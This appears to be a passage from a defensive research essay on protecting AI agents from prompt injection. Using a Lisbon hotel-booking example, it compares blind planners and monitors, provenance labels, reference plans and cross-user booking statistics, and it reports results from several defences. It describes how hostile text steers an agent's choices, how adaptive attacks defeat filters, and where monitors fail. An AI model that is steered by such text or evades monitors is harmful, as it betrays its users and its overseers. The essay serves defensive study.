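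These attacks were fixed in advance, as they were in the tests of FIDES. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and specially trained models once looked just as strong on fixed attacks, but when other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 such defences, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether rules enforced outside the model hold up better, using Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45% to 27%. The test used one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, so the result is mildly encouraging at best.

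### The two designs in Lisbon

For the hotel request, a blind planner might write a program that searches for hotels in Lisbon, has a quarantined model choose one, and books it. The table compares everything this program could do, whatever the listings contain, with the accept set, which is what a blind monitor would approve.

| Possible outcome | Blind planner, no monitor | Blind monitor, ordinary planner |
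|---|---|---|
| Passport details go to a stranger | Impossible, because the program sends no email | Blocked, unless the monitor makes a mistake |
| The agent books two hotels | Impossible, because the program books once | Blocked, if the monitor remembers the first booking |
| The agent books a room at 400 euros | Possible, unless the program checks the price | Blocked, if the call states the true price |
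| The agent books the cheating hotel instead of another suitable one | Possible | Approved |
| The hotel is full and the agent has to try another | Fails, unless the program has a branch for this | Approved |

The blind planner is safer against actions unrelated to the task, but it is not automatically safer about the details. If the quarantined model can return any hotel's name, hostile text can select one the user would never have accepted. The program could prevent this by using ordinary code to remove every hotel over 150 euros and then asking the quarantined model for a number from 1 to 16. The agent could then make only the same 16 bookings that the blind monitor would approve, but the cheating hotel's owner could still determine which one it makes.

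A system can use both designs, so that an action runs only if the program contains it and the monitor approves it. The monitor could then catch a missing price check and the program would rule out the email, but neither would block the cheating hotel.

### When the steps are in an email

Now suppose the user has rented a flat and asks the agent to do whatever the host's email says is necessary before arrival. The host asks the guest to fill in a registration form, pay a city tax of 24 euros and reply with an arrival time. A blind planner can't write this plan, because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read.

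Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls and final answer would be right for all possible data. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the tasks in each of its banking and Slack (workplace messaging) environments. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES failed these by design, because the policy blocked any payment once the planner had read the file.

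If the planner can predict the possible steps, it can list them in advance. For a request to add any meeting proposed by email to the calendar, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no when asked whether an email proposes one. The planner sees only that answer, and a second query extracts the date and time without showing them to the planner. For the flat, the list could include the form, a tax payment of up to 30 euros, and a reply. Each is either needed or not, so the email can determine which of eight combinations is used, which amounts to three bits, plus the details of each step. But if the host also wants a copy of the guest's passport, the agent has to stop because that step isn't on the list.

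An ordinary planner with a blind monitor can at least attempt the whole task, because the planner reads the email and can propose steps that nobody predicted. The monitor then has to decide whether the host's email contains a request for 24 euros, and it can't see the email. If it accepts the planner's figure, hostile text can turn 24 euros into 2,400. If it doesn't, it has to refuse the honest payment as well, or ask the user, who wanted the agent to read the email. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this the deepest open problem for defences that work outside the model, and they know of no principled way to tell which of these tasks an agent can do securely.

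## What else could the monitor be shown without exposing it?

A blind monitor could check the payment to the flat's host if it were given the amount requested in the hidden email, 24 euros. Something else has to read the email to extract that amount, and whatever it passes on becomes a new input to the monitor. The verdict is then Check(q, p, e), where e is the extra evidence.

Extra evidence e can reveal steering that isn't visible in the plan alone. But if the hidden text can influence e, it can also influence which plans the monitor approves. The accept set becomes A(q, e), and an attacker who controls e can choose among as many accept sets as e has values.

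Most of this danger goes away if the monitor can use the evidence only to refuse plans that it would otherwise have approved. Every A(q, e) then lies inside the original A(q), so hostile text can cause refusals but can't get anything new approved. The rule doesn't help with the host's email, because there the monitor needs the evidence to justify approving a payment, and a forged figure of 2,400 euros would also seem to justify one.

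### Facts that trusted software looks up

Ordinary software can look up some facts without any language model reading a stranger's text. Anthropic lets organisations give the Claude Code classifier a list of trusted repositories, storage buckets and web domains, and the classifier treats any other destination as somewhere stolen data could go. It also treats a code repository as private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or an earlier check in the session shows that it is public. A missing fact is therefore more likely to cause a needless refusal than a leak.

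For the Lisbon request, software could use the guest ratings in the booking site's database to give the monitor the chosen hotel's rank among the 16 suitable ones. Suppose honest planners book one of the four best-rated hotels 90% of the time, and the cheating hotel is equally likely to have any rank. A monitor that refuses every hotel ranked below fourth would block 75% of the attacks and 10% of the honest bookings. Without the ranks, no rule could block a larger share of attacks than of honest bookings.

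A number from 1 to 16 can't carry a persuasive message, though an owner can still distort it by buying fake reviews. The software also has to set the lookup address itself. If the planner supplies it, hostile text can control which page the "fact" comes from.

### Labels that show where each argument came from

Claude Code's classifier couldn't trace the name of the computing job "abc123". A label would show the monitor that the name came from the job list, without showing it the list. A label could also show that an account number came from a stranger's email when the user had typed a different one.

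CaMeL's policies use labels in this way. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's rule for sending email, which requires the recipient to come from the user and every recipient to have permission to read the contents. The paper points out that the rule does not stop an attack that leaves the flow of data unchanged, such as one that adds a phishing advertisement to a message for the right person.

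Trusted software writes the labels, so the monitor's exposure is small if the software picks them from a fixed list such as "user", "contacts" and "outside email". A label that includes the sender's address or a page's title would let outsiders write text that the monitor reads.

Accurate labels are harder to get from an ordinary planner, which reads everything in one context. Strictly, every argument it writes must be labeled with every source it has read. Software could instead search the user's messages and the tool results for each argument and report where it appears. That would show where the planner could have found a value, but not why it chose that value.

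In the Lisbon example, the monitor needs that missing reason to tell an honest booking from a steered one. Both would carry the label "hotel listing", because any hotel's name has to come from its listing.

### A second plan made from the request alone

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives the monitor a reference plan. A second planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, predicts which actions the request needs. Ordinary code checks each action the agent proposes against this plan. It approves exact matches and blocks any tool that isn't in the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless, as it is between "last_week" and "lastweek".

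Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 prompt injection cases. They told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to injections wouldn't hide PlanGuard's effect. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and 0% of the time with it.

The code produced the same zero without the language model, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in the benchmark's direct-harm section and 38% in its data-theft section. Adding the language model cut these rates to about 1% and 3%. The benchmark's attacks mostly try to make the agent use a tool that the user's task doesn't need, which the code is designed to block. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks that change the arguments of a tool the user asked for.

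A second planner that never reads the untrusted text can write a reference plan from the request alone. Showing the monitor this plan doesn't expose it to the text, but it also adds no new information, because the monitor already has the request. The limit on how much steering the monitor can detect therefore doesn't change, and re-planning can only help a real monitor get closer to it.

PlanGuard's language model is somewhat exposed because it also reads the agent's reasoning, the kind of prose Anthropic strips out. Gong and Deng argue that this model would be hard to attack, since hostile text in a tool's arguments would often break the required format. They didn't test such attacks, and their argument doesn't cover the reasoning, which has no required format.

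Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard can't check arguments that must come from the text. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the reference plan can confirm that a payment is expected, but not who should receive it or how much it should be. In the Lisbon example, the second planner can write "search, then book one hotel", which is enough to catch a second booking or an email to a stranger. It can't name the hotel, because it hasn't seen the listings. For the rented flat, it would probably leave out the registration form, and the code would then block a legitimate step.

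*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a defence called MELON, which runs each step again with the untrusted text in view but the user's task hidden. If the agent makes the same call anyway, MELON treats this as evidence of injection. For example, an agent that books a hotel when it can't see a request for one probably got the idea from a listing. The monitor would need only one bit, whether the two calls matched. However, an instruction that only sways a choice the user asked the agent to make may have no effect in the second run.

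### The planner's stated intent

A planner could state its goal to the monitor. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two reviewers that used the same small model. The blind reviewer saw the user's words, the proposed command and a record of earlier calls. The other also saw the planner's stated goal and a passage quoted from the user as authority. Code checked the quotation word for word.

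The 96 requests were for an agent to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage. Many were ambiguous, but none involved hostile text. The original requests referred to the work environment by terms that appeared nowhere in it, so in many runs the agent stopped to ask what was meant. The researchers then ran a clarified version with a sentence explaining the term. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome. A run can count as both unauthorised and unfinished.

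| Requests | Outcome | Blind reviewer | Reviewer that saw the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Completed safely | 10 | 7 |
| Original | Unauthorised change | 10 | 2 |
| Original | Left unfinished | 76 | 87 |
| Clarified | Completed safely | 32 | 19 |
| Clarified | Unauthorised change | 25 | 18 |
| Clarified | Left unfinished | 39 | 59 |

On the original requests, showing the reviewer the stated intent seemed to prevent most of the unauthorised changes. On the clarified requests, the difference in unauthorised changes could have been chance, but the drop in safely completed tasks was too large for that. Among the clarified runs that changed anything, 49% included an unauthorised change when the reviewer saw the intent and 43% when it didn't. Seeing the intent made the reviewer refuse more often, but there was little sign that it helped the reviewer tell good commands from bad ones.

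Every unauthorised change on the clarified requests came from a request about a range of tickets, such as cancelling the user's stale jobs within that range. The planner had picked the wrong jobs and described its choice accurately. Neither reviewer could see the computer system, so neither could check whether a job was stale or belonged to the user. A trusted lookup of each job's owner would probably have helped more than the planner's explanation did.

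The same was true of a third arrangement, in which the planner had no tools and the small model wrote each command from the planner's stated goal. It made unauthorised changes in 29 of the clarified runs. But the planner had named all 181 changed objects in advance, so a person checking the log afterwards could find the mistakes.

The quotation check was more clearly useful. In a separate test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues added a request to the planner's copy of the user's message, as if the planner had picked up a suggestion from a project file. The planner quoted the added sentence in 33 submissions to the reviewer, and the code rejected all of them because the user had never written it. The quotation also adds little exposure, because the planner can choose which of the user's words to quote but can't add any.

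The stated goal is riskier, since it can contain up to 100 words of free text from a planner that has read everything. The researchers didn't test a planner that was trying to mislead the reviewer. They cite a study by Sreevatsa and colleagues in which an untrusted model's comments helped a monitor judge its code, even under deliberate attack. Hiding a model's explanations therefore isn't always the better choice. But the monitor in that study could compare the comments with the finished code, while the reviewer in the Lisbon example would have nothing to check "this hotel suits the user best" against.

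A designer could have the planner state its intent in a form that software can check. The planner might have to give one of five reasons for its choice, such as "cheapest" or "best rated", and software would confirm that the reason was true. Barring ties, at most five of the 16 hotels could then pass, which lowers the limit on steering from 4 bits to 2.3. Hostile text could still affect which of those five the agent booked, but it couldn't get the agent to book a hotel that ranked first on none of the five measures. However, no reason on the list would suit a user who wanted somewhere quiet with a bit of character.

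### A verdict from a separate reader

The dual-LLM pattern can also be applied to the monitor. One model reads the untrusted text and reports on it, and a second model, which never sees the text, gives the verdict. Pramod and colleagues built such a monitor while preparing their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. The benchmark covers prompt injection and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests.

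They report testing the split monitor only on the decomposition attacks, where it did badly. It gave about a quarter of the harmless transcripts the highest possible suspicion score, so no threshold could keep false alarms to the 10% they allowed. In a further check, they traced most of this to the reader's summaries, which primed the second model to see harm. They left the design out of their main comparison and give no result for it on prompt injection, so we don't know whether it would protect an agent from hostile text.

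Another two-part monitor in the benchmark did much better. Its reader picks out at least five suspicious passages, and a second model judges the agent from those passages and the user's first message. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 99.5% of the transcripts in which an agent had obeyed an injection. But the reader copies the passages word for word, so the second model can still be exposed to the hostile instruction.

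A reader that could answer only "clean" or "suspicious" would prevent this. Anthropic already does something similar in Claude Code, where probes check tool results and warn the agent. If a warning could only make the monitor refuse more, then even when hostile text fooled the reader, the agent would be at least as safe as with a blind monitor alone.

An attacker can also use refusals to steer a system's choices. If the system drops any hotel whose page triggers a warning, a rival could post a suspicious-looking review on an honest hotel's page and make it lose the booking. Sending all warnings to the user would avoid this, but would interrupt them more often.

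### The text itself

AgentWatcher is a sighted monitor that reads only the parts of the text that seem to have influenced the action. A language model processes the request, the text and the proposed action together, and software measures how much attention the model gives each part of the text when it processes the action. The software keeps the three most influential spots and some surrounding words, for a total of about 630 tokens (words or parts of words). A second, small model reads these extracts alongside the task, the action and a list of rules, and decides whether they contain an injected instruction.

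On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tested it on long documents, where a quarter of the attacks were meant to insert an advertisement into the model's answer. Inserting an advertisement is closer to the cheating hotel's aim than theft is. Up to 89% of attacks on these documents succeeded without a defence, and at most 6% did with AgentWatcher.

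In the Lisbon example, AgentWatcher might well find the instruction in the cheating hotel's listing. It would have less evidence to use if the owner had only lied about the view, because a false description contains no instruction.

The rules can also let an attack through. One rule treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, so that an agent can follow instructions in an email when the user has told it to. A demand for 2,400 euros in the host's email might pass as part of the task under that rule. AgentWatcher can also flag harmless text. On one shopping task, it classified a friend's request for a light bulb as an injection because the user had asked for pencils.

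Wang, Zou and colleagues tried to measure how much reading untrusted text exposes a monitor to attack. On a set of code-completion tasks, ordinary attacks succeeded 2% to 3% of the time against the monitor AgentWatcher. Attacks that also addressed the monitor, or that an automated search had tuned against it, succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. The increase is modest, but the researchers caution that strong adaptive attacks remain very hard to resist. Each check takes about eight seconds, so they suggest running checks only before risky actions.

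The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues shows how much a monitor gains from seeing more. All its prompt injection transcripts contain a hostile instruction, which the agent obeys in some and refuses in others. The first score in the table is the chance that the monitor rates a random transcript where the agent obeys as more suspicious than a random one where it refuses, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

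| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Score | Caught with at most 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Everything so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.521 | No threshold met the limit |

The monitor in the first row caught most of the attacks without seeing any tool results. The wider view in the second row added 18 percentage points, although some of that gain may have come from the user's request, which the first monitor also didn't see. The third monitor had the same wide view but did little better than guessing, because it reacted to the hostile instruction whether or not the agent had obeyed it. The first monitor had an advantage that Claude Code's classifier lacks, because the agent stated in prose what it was about to do.

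A designer can use both kinds of monitor and require each to approve an action. Even if hostile text completely fools the sighted monitor, an action that the blind one rejects still won't go through, so the combined accept set always lies inside A(q). The blind monitor is no more exposed than before, but the false-alarm rates can add up, and the user has to wait for the slower check.

### Counting bookings across many users

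A match between two users' bookings could give a monitor some information, and comparing many users' bookings could give it much more. For that larger comparison, the monitor would need only the number of bookings at each hotel.

Suppose 160 users send the same Lisbon request in one month, and honest agents choose evenly and independently among the 16 hotels. Each hotel then gets 10 bookings on average. The number for any one hotel follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of

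√(160 × 1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 3.1.

The monitor could raise an alarm when any hotel reaches 22 bookings. A particular hotel has about a 0.043% chance of reaching 22 by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 16 does is at most 16 times that, or about 0.7%.

If hostile text takes effect in a quarter of the sessions, the cheating hotel gets about 30% of the bookings (47 or 48). The table shows the chance of an alarm for this attack and three others.

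| Situation | Honest average for the hotel | Average under attack | Alarm level | Chance that the hotel triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of all agents steered | 10 | 47.5 | 22 | Over 99% |
| A tenth of all agents steered | 10 | 25 | 22 | About 77% |
| Three chosen users steered | 10 | 12.8 | 22 | Under 1% |
| A quarter steered to a hotel that honest agents choose 60% of the time | 96 | 112 | 117 | About 22% |

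In the first case, about 40 of the hotel's 47 or 48 bookings come from steering. Once the alarm has identified the hotel, the monitor can hold further bookings there while a person reads the listing. A person has to check because a price cut or a favourable magazine article could cause the same surge.

The calculation depends on some generous assumptions. Real users have different dates and budgets, so the number of suitable hotels varies. Trusted software would have to count them for each request and add up each hotel's chances of being booked. A hotel that was one of 16 options for one user and one of five for another would have an expected total of 1/16 + 1/5 bookings from those two. Somebody also has to see bookings from many users, as an agent's provider or a booking site might. The users have to be real too, since a rival could set off the alarm with sham bookings.

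The least realistic assumption is that agents choose hotels independently and evenly. Real planners would favor the best-rated hotel, which would soon set off the alarm. The monitor therefore needs each hotel's normal share of bookings as a baseline, perhaps from people who book without an agent. Even if the monitor knew this share exactly, as the last row of the table assumes, it would usually miss an attack that steered a quarter of the agents to an already popular hotel, because many of those agents would have booked it anyway. A baseline built from bookings that were already steered would hide the attack altogether. Successful hostile text in all 16 listings would also hide it, because the bookings would be evenly spread again.

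Pramod and colleagues' benchmark scores one transcript at a time, and they suggest an injection campaign across users as a natural next subject. They cite Meerkat, a system that searches many transcripts together, on the argument that some failures are visible only in aggregate. An attack on a few chosen people wouldn't be visible that way, because three extra bookings are within the hotel's normal monthly variation. An attacker who wants one particular traveller to stay at a certain hotel needs only one booking.
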